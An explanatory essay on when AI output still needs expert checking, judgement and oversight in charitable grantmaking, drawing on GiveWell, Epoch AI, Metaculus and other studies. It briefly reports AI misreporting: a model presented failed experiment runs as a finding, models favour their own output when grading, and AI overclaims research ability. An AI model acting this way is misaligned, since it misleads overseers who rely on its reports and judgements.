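Staff still have to check every extra critique a model produces. A model could write 150 as easily as 15, but reading them all at four minutes each would take 10 hours. The useful share would probably fall too, because the model had already tried to pick its best 15. If a useful critique is worth $100 and reading one costs $6.67, staff should stop when the next critique has less than about a 7% chance of being useful.

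When a smaller share of the AI's critiques is useful, the checker's mistakes also make up a larger share of the critiques accepted. Suppose an expert recognises every useful critique but also accepts 5% of the bad ones. If 15 of 100 critiques are useful, the expert accepts those 15 and about 4 bad ones, so about 22% of the accepted critiques are bad. If 30 are useful, only about 10% of the accepted critiques are bad.

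A better AI therefore makes an hour of checking more valuable, because the expert finds twice as many useful critiques in the same time. In the economic sense, the AI complements the expert at this step. But it does not reduce the staff time per report, because someone still has to read all 15 critiques.

### Whether the model or the design was at fault

GiveWell kept its method simple, using ordinary chat interfaces, and suspected that a more complex system would bring only small gains. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, Todd, an outside critic, argues that the method's limitations came from this simple design, in which a single model received all the documents at once and had to find problems, check them and estimate their importance.

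Todd built a system that divides this work among several AI agents. One splits the programme into topics, and a separate agent investigates each topic, using a short brief on what GiveWell has already taken into account. Another checks every citation and factual claim. The next uses GiveWell's spreadsheet to calculate how far each problem could change the result, whereas in GiveWell's trial the AI had often given figures, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness, with no sound basis. Two more agents then argue over the remaining critiques, and a final one writes them up.

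The system produced 31 critiques on water chlorination. The checking agent passed 30, and 28 survived the argument, about 90% of the original 31. Todd reports no invented sources and a total cost of about $30.

The 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15% to 30%. GiveWell's figure is the share of critiques that its researchers judged could matter to their conclusions, while Todd's is the share that his AI agents let through, and he acknowledges that the agents may have been too lenient. He counts four critical and three moderate findings, and 7 out of 31 is 23%, within GiveWell's range. GiveWell's AI had also raised one of the four critical findings, that chlorine does not kill the parasite *Cryptosporidium* well, but without a verified source.

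Readers raised two further doubts. Todd's system used Claude while GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT, so the choice of model could explain some of the difference. His agents might also have seen GiveWell's published account of its trial.

GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the original method. Most of the agents act as different types of critic, which GiveWell calls "personas", and a few other stages control quality. The reply gave no figures, but it supports Todd's view that the design mattered. GiveWell also thought the useful share had roughly doubled by December 2025, before it adopted a new design, so the model mattered too.

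If an AI agent catches invented sources before an expert reads the list, p rises because fewer bad critiques remain, and c falls because the expert no longer has to look for sources that do not exist. But the gain depends on the agent rejecting the right critiques, and an agent that passes 30 out of 31 critiques saves the expert little reading.

### Finding errors in published research

A funder may also use AI to check other people's work. One basic check is whether running a study's code on its data gives the published numbers. At ten leading economics journals, this check costs an average of about $365 per study. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether ChatGPT could help.

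One experiment randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science study, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses to test whether a finding holds up. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT for everything and could not read the article or look at its data or code themselves.

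| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-led teams were slower to reproduce the results than human-only and AI-assisted teams. The latter two took about the same time, although members of AI-assisted teams later said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

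AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, which is the most worrying result for a funder. Major errors are those that could affect a study's claims, such as a mistake in defining a variable. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people using AI may have felt less responsible for the result, but the experiment did not test this.

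The teams using AI missed real errors but did not report significantly more false ones. A funder cannot correct an error that nobody has noticed, whereas GiveWell's researchers could discard a bad critique after a few minutes.

The AI-led teams' 37% success rate could still be useful, because a successful reproduction is easy to confirm by comparing two sets of numbers. Suppose a fully automated system reproduced 37 of 100 studies and people checked only the other 63. At $365 per study, this would save about $13,500, minus the cost of the AI. But nobody would have checked the code of those 37 studies for errors, and code with a serious mistake can still reproduce the published numbers exactly. The 37% rate is also only a rough guide to how such a system would perform, because each AI-led team had several researchers helping ChatGPT.

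The experiment used only 12 studies and ran between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what a better-designed system could achieve. That result is weak evidence of how often a current model would succeed. People with AI help also detected fewer major errors. This might persist with newer models if the help made people pay less attention, but not if the cause was time lost to ChatGPT's mistakes.

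### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

More recent models have been better but still need checking. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

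In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard.

When AI output scores 65%, an expert saves less than 65% of their time, because they have to find out which parts are wrong. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusions could easily have believed them, because finding the mistake required examining the experiment's settings.

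Suppose a task takes an expert 10 hours, and the expert has to redo it completely if the AI's version is unacceptable. An acceptable version saves those 10 hours, minus the time spent checking it. Under the earlier rule, if checking takes 2 hours, using the AI saves time on average whenever its work has more than a 20% chance of being acceptable. If the mistakes are so well hidden that checking takes 7 hours, the chance must be above 70%.

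Some tasks no longer need much checking. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. Charts are also quick to check, since an expert can compare them with the data.

A funder should stop checking a task when the expected harm from mistakes is less than the cost of finding them. If p is the chance that an output is right and D is the damage from using a wrong one, checking is no longer worthwhile when:

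(1 − p) × D < c

If a check would catch every mistake, it is worth doing when the expected damage from skipping it exceeds its cost. If a bad chart costs $50 to fix and 5% of charts are bad, the expected damage is $2.50 per chart, less than the cost of two minutes of an expert's time. For an estimate used in a large grant, a mistake might cost $20,000 and a check $200, so checking is worthwhile as long as at least 1 in 100 estimates are wrong. Experts may therefore keep checking high-stakes research long after they stop checking charts.

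### If AI can do the checking

AI can already do some kinds of checking well. When King and Worthington rechecked AI decisions about whether reviewers' claims matched a manuscript, they agreed with nearly all of them. Checking whether a source exists or whether a number matches a spreadsheet is similar, because the AI can look up the answer in a document.

Judging which findings matter has been harder. In 2025, GiveWell found that AI was no help in filtering the critiques it had generated. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A funder that asked a model to choose between the model's assessment of a programme and an expert's could therefore end up with the worse one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own output and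 could make it worse.

Model output can also overstate what the model has achieved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one people had recently developed. The best attempts achieved only 15% of that technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will nevertheless produce claims that it can automate such research.

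Using a different model as the checker should reduce the problem of models favouring their own work, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a second AI normally catches 80% of wrong claims. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 4 wrong claims remain. If the second AI shares the misunderstanding behind half of the wrong claims, it misses all 10 of those and catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 remain. An expert who makes different mistakes is therefore valuable as a checker, even if they catch fewer errors overall.

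Experts could also check a sample of the AI's decisions. Suppose an AI filter cuts GiveWell's 15 critiques to 5 and keeps 2 of the 2.25 useful ones. Reading time falls from 60 minutes to 20. Including 15 minutes of setup, the time per useful critique falls from about 33 minutes to 18. To find out what the filter discards, staff could read all 15 critiques for one report in ten, which would raise the average to only about 19 minutes. The AI would then replace about 60% of the expert's reading time per report, and part of the remaining time would go on checking the filter.

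As with the programme reviews earlier, total demand for experts could still rise. If a funder used the filter and the sampling to red team 200 reports instead of 100, it would need about 130 hours of expert time, up from 125.

Some of the remaining work is choosing what to study rather than checking AI output. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Some checks require value judgements, such as how much weight to give the stigma of a false syphilis diagnosis relative to lives saved. Others require information that is not in any document. For example, GiveWell plans to talk to local officials to find out whether chlorine dispensers delay investment in piped water.

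## Value judgements and responsibility for the decision

A funder with a perfect forecast of what a programme will achieve must still decide what those results are worth. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues define judgement as working out the payoff of each action in each situation that might arise. For example, a bank can use AI to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. To decide whether to block the payment, the bank must also judge how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. If decisions need both prediction and judgement, cheaper prediction can make judgement more valuable.

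### Two funders with the same forecast

Suppose two funders each have $1 million to spend on one of two programmes, and both accept an AI's forecasts of the results.

| | Children's deaths averted | Incomes doubled for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 200 | 1,000 |
| Programme B | 100 | 10,000 |

Suppose programme A averts 200 deaths and doubles 1,000 incomes, while programme B averts 100 deaths and doubles 10,000 incomes. A is better if a funder values averting one death more than doubling 90 incomes. A funder who values it as much as doubling 100 incomes chooses A (21,000 against 20,000), and one who values it as much as doubling 50 chooses B (15,000 against 11,000). The two funders agree on all the facts, so a better AI would not resolve their disagreement.

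The forecast makes judgement about the weight more valuable, because the choice of programme now depends on it. If the funders had known only that each programme would avert about 150 deaths and double about 5,500 incomes, any weight would have led to the same result. With the forecast, a funder that values averting a death as much as doubling 50 incomes, but carelessly uses a weight of 100, chooses the wrong programme and loses the equivalent of 4,000 doubled incomes.

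A forecast can also make a value judgement unnecessary. If the forecast had shown that A would both avert more deaths and double more incomes, both funders would have chosen A without having to weigh deaths against incomes.

### When the result reverses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, work out when each effect is stronger. In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action worth S and a risky one worth R if conditions are good and r if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and without a forecast the safe action is better on average. Judgement means noticing a hidden opportunity that makes success worth more than it seemed, or a hidden cost that makes it worth less.

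Suppose an established programme is worth 10 units, and a new one is worth 14 if it works and nothing if it fails. There is a 20% chance of a hidden benefit that adds 8 units to the new programme's value if it works, and a 20% chance of a hidden drawback that subtracts 8. A contraception programme, for example, might give women some autonomy, a benefit that the funder's calculations leave out.

Without a forecast, the new programme is worth 7 units on average, so the funder chooses the established one, which is worth 10. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't change that choice, but noticing a hidden opportunity raises the new programme's average to 11, so the funder switches and gains 1 unit. This happens 20% of the time, so judgement is worth 0.2 units.

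With a perfect forecast, the funder chooses the new programme whenever it will work. Noticing a hidden opportunity no longer changes the decision, because the funder would choose the programme anyway. But a hidden cost cuts the programme's value to 6, so noticing one and switching back gains 4 units. The programme works half the time and has a hidden cost 20% of the time, so judgement is now worth 0.4 units, twice as much as without the forecast.

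If success is worth 16 units instead of 14, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Judgement is worth 0.4 units without the forecast and 0.2 with it. In general, if a person is equally good at noticing opportunities and costs, better prediction raises the value of judgement only when:

S − r > 2(R − S)

The possible loss from the risky action must be more than twice the possible gain. A funder with better forecasts should therefore look for people who can find flaws in a promising programme, and has less need for people who can see the potential in a doubtful one.

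In the other model, from *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, judgement is thinking that takes time. A forecast usually complements judgement because it lets the decision-maker skip situations that will not arise and concentrate on those that might. If thinking is so slow that it is never worthwhile, a better forecast does not change its value. If it is so quick that the decision-maker would have thought through every situation anyway, the forecast replaces some of that thinking, and prediction and judgement become substitutes.

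Both models assume that judgement is accurate when people use it. In both, "judgement" covers noticing a hidden cost, which is often a matter of fact, and deciding how much that cost matters, which is a matter of values. An AI that reads more widely than the expert may be better at noticing hidden costs.

### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell publishes the values it uses, which it calls moral weights. GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 and measures everything else against it.

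| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability | 2.3 |
| Preventing lifelong disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Preventing a newborn's death | 84 |
| Preventing a 40-year-old's death | 86 |
| Preventing a five-year-old's death | 134 |

GiveWell has changed these weights substantially. In early 2019, they came mainly from the personal values of staff, and averting a child's death counted for 48 and an adult's for 85. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who put more value on saving lives than staff had, especially young children's lives. GiveWell raised both weights to 100, and later used a survey of about 70 large donors to vary them by age. With the forecasts in the example above, it would have chosen programme B before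 the IDinsight survey and programme A afterwards.

Small changes in weights can also change a ranking. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* gives very rough estimates of what $10,000 can do: double the consumption of 15 people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. With weights of 1 for each doubling of consumption, 30 for each child treated for clubfoot, and 127 for each death prevented among children aged one to four, these come to 15, 240 and 254 units. Raising the clubfoot weight to 32 would put it ahead of malaria, though GiveWell's full calculations include other benefits. No amount of evidence about malaria would show which clubfoot weight is right.

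Coefficient Giving, another large funder, values health, relative to income, 25% more highly than GiveWell does (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). About 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health, so this raises their value to Coefficient Giving by about 19%. GiveWell is also more sceptical of evidence, especially for speculative grants, and includes more secondary benefits, so Coefficient Giving multiplies GiveWell's figures by a further 1.6. In this case, disagreements about facts and methods matter more than disagreements about values, so better evidence could remove much of the gap.

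### Whether AI can learn the weights

Agrawal and colleagues point out that each time someone overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gains an example to learn from, and that with enough examples prediction can replace that person's judgement. They expect this to be hardest where cases are rare, people keep information private, or staff do not want to train their replacement.

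GiveWell has already done part of this by writing its weights into a spreadsheet. Applying a weight of 127 to another 100 programmes takes no more moral thought than applying it to one. When forecasts are easy to produce, a good set of weights can therefore become much more valuable without taking any longer to choose. People need to do more work on the weights only when new kinds of outcome come up, such as autonomy or relief from stigma after fistula surgery.

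An organisation that has not written down its weights could use a model to infer them from its past grants. If a funder chose programme A, it seems to value preventing a death more than doubling 90 incomes. But if it privately doubted the forecast and expected programme B to double only 5,000 incomes, choosing A would imply only a weight above 40. The choice alone is not enough to separate the funder's values from its beliefs, and a model given only Coefficient Giving's and GiveWell's grants might misclassify a disagreement about evidence as a moral one. A model trained on GiveWell's grants from before the 2019 survey would also have inferred a weight that GiveWell was about to abandon.

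A fair test would therefore give the model the forecasts the funder believed at the time and check its predictions against later decisions involving different trade-offs. Even then, a perfect score would show only that the model could copy the funder's choices, including the mistaken ones.

Asking people directly has its own problems. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on pilots for GiveWell in Kenya and India in 2025. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of extra cash transfers would make them choose a cash programme over one that saved another child's life. Nearly everyone said the same when the alternative was giving a young woman access to family planning. Methods meant to make hypothetical answers more realistic did not make them more consistent.

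These refusals make it hard to define the weight a model should learn. If a quarter of people give an infinite answer, the average is infinite but the median is still finite. If nearly everyone does, the median is infinite too. A model could still produce a number, but it would depend on how its designers chose to treat people who rejected the question.

AI might be more useful for helping people work out their own values. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that algorithms could be "thought partners" that help people reach the choices they would make after careful reflection. For example, a model could show a funder that one of its grants implies a weight above 90 and another a weight below 60, so that the funder can decide which it endorses.

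Designers of an AI tool must also decide whether to build the weights into it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends keeping forecasts separate from preferences when goals may change, so that users can apply new weights to the same forecasts. But if people apply decision rules badly, building the preferences into the tool can work better. A tool for several funders should therefore report its forecasts for deaths and incomes separately, while one that screens thousands of applications for a single funder could give a yes or no.

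### Whose values should count

The need for value judgements is a weaker argument for keeping experts than it first appears. An epidemiologist may know better than anyone how many deaths vitamin A prevents, but that knowledge does not show how many doublings of income are as valuable as preventing one death. In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, a speaker says that these are philosophical questions on which GiveWell has no particular comparative advantage.

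Experts can still improve other people's value judgements by describing the outcomes. Someone who has treated children with clubfoot can explain what living with it is like, and a donor who has never met such a child may then change how much weight they give the condition. GiveWell said it looked beyond its own staff partly because they have limited insight into the lives of the people it helps.

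Donors also have a claim to make these value judgements, since they provide the money. GiveWell publishes a tool that lets them enter their own weights and see how its top charities compare. It has also introduced a lower cost-effectiveness threshold for programmes that raise incomes. In a June 2025 podcast, GiveWell explained that a donor who gives income gains twice its standard weight should find these programmes about as cost-effective as its usual recommendations.

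### Choosing the question

Deciding what to investigate is another kind of judgement, and it depends partly on values. The value of answering a question is the chance that the answer will change the decision, multiplied by the gain if it does.

The funder with a weight of 100 prefers programme A by 21,000 units to 20,000. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A will avert only 180 deaths, which would make it worth 19,000. Finding this out would let the funder switch to B and gain 1,000 units, so the research is worth 0.3 × 1,000, or 300 units. Research into whether B will double only 8,000 incomes instead of 10,000 is worth nothing, because the funder would choose A either way.

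Answering the two questions would not help the funder with a weight of 50, because B stays ahead whatever the answers are. So nobody can tell which research is worth commissioning without knowing what the funder values.

The Unjournal's Pivotal Questions project tries to find such questions by asking funders directly. It then works with each organisation to make the question precise and asks people there what they believe before they see the new evaluations. Where possible, it also posts the question on a forecasting site such as Metaculus. The experts who evaluate the relevant papers focus on that question, and a final report gives an overall estimate.

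Making a question precise takes some skill. In its original call for suggestions, The Unjournal rated sample questions by how clearly someone could answer them. "Could advances in AI lead to risks of very bad outcomes" scored 3 out of 10, partly because "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. The question of whether creatine raises the IQ of vegetarians scored 8. This approach favours measurable questions, and The Unjournal has left open whether to add questions about values later.

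The answer to a question can change one funder's decision but not another's, even when both care about the topic. In March 2026 The Unjournal held a workshop on the WELLBY, a unit based on how satisfied people say they are with their lives. The Unjournal says the choice of measure can decide whether StrongMinds, a charity that provides therapy, ranks above or below malaria nets. But when GiveWell used WELLBYs to compare StrongMinds with one of its top life-saving programmes in 2023, StrongMinds still ranked lower. Unless that analysis was wrong, better evidence on the WELLBY would have been less useful to GiveWell than to a funder whose estimates for the two were closer.

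Once a funder has written down its forecasts, uncertainties and weights, a computer can calculate the value of answering every question in the model. People are then most useful for noticing questions that the model leaves out. Agrawal and colleagues found in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* that cognitive tools make this kind of skill more valuable, but in their basic model the tool does not help to spot opportunities. GiveWell's AI critiques raised a few concerns that its staff had missed, so AI may replace some of this skill too. However, the newest models mostly failed to choose better research questions in Hall and Myers's test.

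### Who answers for the decision

Somebody must also have the authority to commit the money. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) separates four activities: predicting what will happen, evaluating something against a criterion, judging which considerations matter, and authorising action. The cost of one can fall without the others becoming cheaper. An AI could forecast the deaths a vitamin A programme will avert and check the programme's trials against a quality standard for a few dollars, but that would not give it the authority to spend a donor's $1 million.

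An organisation can authorise decisions in advance. If a funder's board sets its software to approve every small grant above a certain score, nobody approves the grants individually. The board is still responsible for the rule, and whoever later adjusts that score is in effect deciding who gets money.

Cochrane holds reviewers responsible for their research, including the decision to use AI. Reviewers who use AI must report its use fully, use it with human oversight, and be able to show that it will not compromise the review's methods or integrity.

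Flemyng says that reviewers who meet the first three expectations have also met the fourth, because oversight essentially means making a conscious, justified decision to use an AI tool. Before using a tool, reviewers should find out where its training and testing data came from and whether it has worked in a relevant setting. They have reason to reject it if the only evidence for it comes from its developer, or if there is no way to monitor or audit it. In the review, they must name the tool and its version, explain how they checked or overrode its output, and describe its limitations.

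The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on control while a system is running. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a June 2026 opinion article, Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a designated person oversee, question and override their output. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. They may never cover a tool that appraises studies for a private funder, unless the law treats that use as high-risk. A Malaysian proposal is more specific about the person, who would need the authority and competence to overrule the system.

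### When a required overseer adds nothing

Reasons for keeping a person involved in a decision can be sorted by whether they would still apply if the AI never made a factual mistake. Those that would no longer apply are about accuracy, and the rest are about accountability, meaning that someone can explain the decision and face the consequences, or consent, meaning that the people affected or paying have agreed to who decides.

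If a model could predict exactly how people in Ghana and Kenya would answer a survey of moral weights, surveying them would no longer make the weights more accurate. But in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*, IDinsight values the surveys partly because they give people living in poverty a say in how GiveWell spends its money. A prediction of their answers would not give them that say.

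Some overseers improve accuracy. The World Economic Forum article describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. Of about 640 overrides, roughly 570 were right and 70 wrong, a net gain of about 500 correct readings. But in several of the clinical studies described earlier, experts who overruled the AI made the results worse.

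Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. The overseer improves accuracy only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an overseer corrects 30% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions, the overseer corrects 30 and spoils 9. If the AI is wrong in only 20, the overseer corrects 6 and spoils about 10, so the decisions would be more accurate without the overseer. An overseer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy but still spends 50 hours on the task at three minutes per decision.

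The overseer may not add accountability either. If they cannot see the evidence, have no time to examine it or lack the power to stop a grant, they can be blamed for a mistake they could not explain or prevent. The managers who chose the tool and set its threshold are in a better position to answer for it. If the donors and recipients never agreed to let the overseer's values decide the matter, having an overseer also does not mean they consented to the decision.

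Requiring a person to review every case can weaken the oversight of important ones. Agrawal and colleagues model someone who has formal authority over many decisions but judges each one less well as the number they monitor grows. In their model, the best policy is for the person to concentrate on the decisions where judgement matters most and let the machine make the rest, including some that the person would have made better. For example, a funder with 50 hours to review 1,000 small grant applications could have its staff set the weights and threshold, read the 50 riskiest applications for half an hour each, and use the remaining time to audit a random sample of the others.

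## What experts add as models improve

Most of the experiments described so far tested one AI at one moment, so they cannot show how an expert's contribution changes as AI improves. To learn that, researchers have to track how well people, machines and the two together do on the same task for years. The closest examples of such long-term comparisons come from chess and forecasting.

### Chess teams

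In freestyle chess, players can use any computer help during a game. Eight large online freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Teams of people and computers, often called centaurs, became known for beating the best chess programs playing alone. People playing without computers later fell too far behind to compete. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Naroditsky wrote that even Magnus Carlsen would stand no chance in a short match against a top program.

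The most detailed data on the teams come from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. He compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to evaluate the moves. If teams and programs had played equally well, teams would have taken about half of the top places in each ranking.

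When Regan ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, centaur teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly less than half. Error size is probably the better measure, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and still be just as good. So the claim that the teams played better than the best programs is less certain than their reputation suggests.

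The comparison is also uneven in time and computing resources. Many of the programs' best results came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. But freestyle teams could use several programs and as much computing power as they could afford, so some of the advantage credited to people may have come from the machines.

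These data cannot show when people stopped adding anything. The series ended in 2008, and although Regan also compared the teams with programs from the next five years, the teams had used older ones. Finding the date would have required pairing good players with each new program and testing whether the pair beat that program alone. The evidence for any particular date is therefore poor, though the common claim that chess proves human help becomes worthless after a few years may be right.

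### Professional forecasters and bots

Forecasting has much better records. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared people with AI bots in six seasons since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. For yes-or-no questions, the team forecast was the median probability.

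The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If professionals give an event an 80% chance and it happens, bots score about −21 if they gave it 65% and 0 if they also gave it 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for all six seasons. For each average, the last column below shows the probability that would give bots that score if professionals had given 80% to an event that happened.

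| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals in the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. A funder extrapolating from those four seasons would have expected its forecasters to stay ahead for a long time.

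The summer result is a statistical tie, which does not prove that the teams are equal. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so the professionals could really be ahead or behind by as much as the difference between an 80% and a 75% forecast. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests, although he works with a company whose system came third in the spring 2026 Cup. One of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple standard prompt, came 33rd among 1,130 people in that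 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The research and checking that developers build around a model therefore seem to matter a lot.

A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. On the ForecastBench scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems. But the superforecasters answered questions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different, later ones. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable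 over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, though the company sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. It cites Metaculus's report that professionals had won every season "by a large margin", which is no longer true of the 2026 results. Its objection about the different questions is stronger, and only new forecasts by people can resolve it.

### Whether people still improve the bots' forecasts

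When the two teams tie, a funder deciding whether to pay for both still needs to know whether people and bots together forecast better than bots alone. Metaculus's spring analysis compared the teams without combining their forecasts, but its figures are enough for a rough estimate.

Under this scoring rule, the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint of their scores. If one team gives an event an 80% chance, the other gives it 60%, and it happens, their average of 70% scores 1 point above the midpoint. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of s points makes this bonus about s²/800. The margin of error in spring 2026 implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points per question, which gives an average bonus of 0.4 points.

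The midpoint was about 0.6 points behind the professionals. Adding the bonus puts the combined forecast about 0.2 points behind the professionals alone and 1 point ahead of the bots alone. A gain of 1 point is like assigning a probability of 80.8% instead of 80% to an event that then happens. This estimate treats every question as yes-or-no and weights the teams equally, and 99 questions are too few to detect a difference this small. Still, it suggests that ten professionals would have added little to the bots, mainly because the two teams seldom disagreed by much.

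Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, study the reverse question of what a weaker AI adds to a stronger forecast. They distinguish *replacement advantage*, which is positive if the AI is more accurate than the existing forecast, from *combination value*, which is how much the AI can improve that forecast. Across 4,974 questions, the best of four small language models had a squared error 25% higher than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the models with those forecasts still reduced the error by 3.35%.

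Their algebra works equally well for an expert joining a stronger AI. Let d be the expert's probability minus the AI's, and e the AI's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expert's best weight, λ, is the same as in the averaging formula earlier, written in terms of disagreement:

λ = −E[de] / E[d²]

The resulting fall in average squared error is:

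(E[de])² / E[d²]

The expert helps if the truth tends to lie on the expert's side of the AI's forecast. Suppose the expert is always 10 percentage points above or below the AI, and events happen 2 points more often than the AI predicted when the expert is higher and 2 points less often when the expert is lower. The funder should then move a fifth of the way from the AI's forecast towards the expert's, which lowers the squared error by 0.0004. If a better AI reduces those 2 points to half a point while the expert still disagrees by 10, the funder should move only a twentieth of the way, and the gain falls to 0.000025.

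The expert's weight has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and the benefit to a sixteenth. An expert can therefore still merit some weight in the forecast long after the improvement is no longer worth the fee.

Tiwari and colleagues found that models added less to forecasts made by many traders or forecasters, perhaps because those forecasts already reflected most of the information the models had. A funder might likewise expect an expert to add less to the work of an AI that has searched widely. De Neufville describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. An expert whose value came from reading such sources would now add much less.

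Another AI can also supply the disagreement that makes a second forecast useful. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts. The best groups combined accurate models that differed, and Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell again in teams of 30 or more, as weaker bots joined. Before paying a person for a second forecast, a funder should check whether a different model would add as much for a few cents.

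### The dispute over doctors

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and the investors and entrepreneurs Vinod and Neal Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with AI. Their main premise, quoted in Medical Economics, is that when AI is consistently better than people alone, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids". If so, doctors who try to correct such an AI would make care worse on average. They consider five tasks that depend on thinking rather than physical skill, including questioning patients, diagnosis and managing chronic disease. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they predict that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

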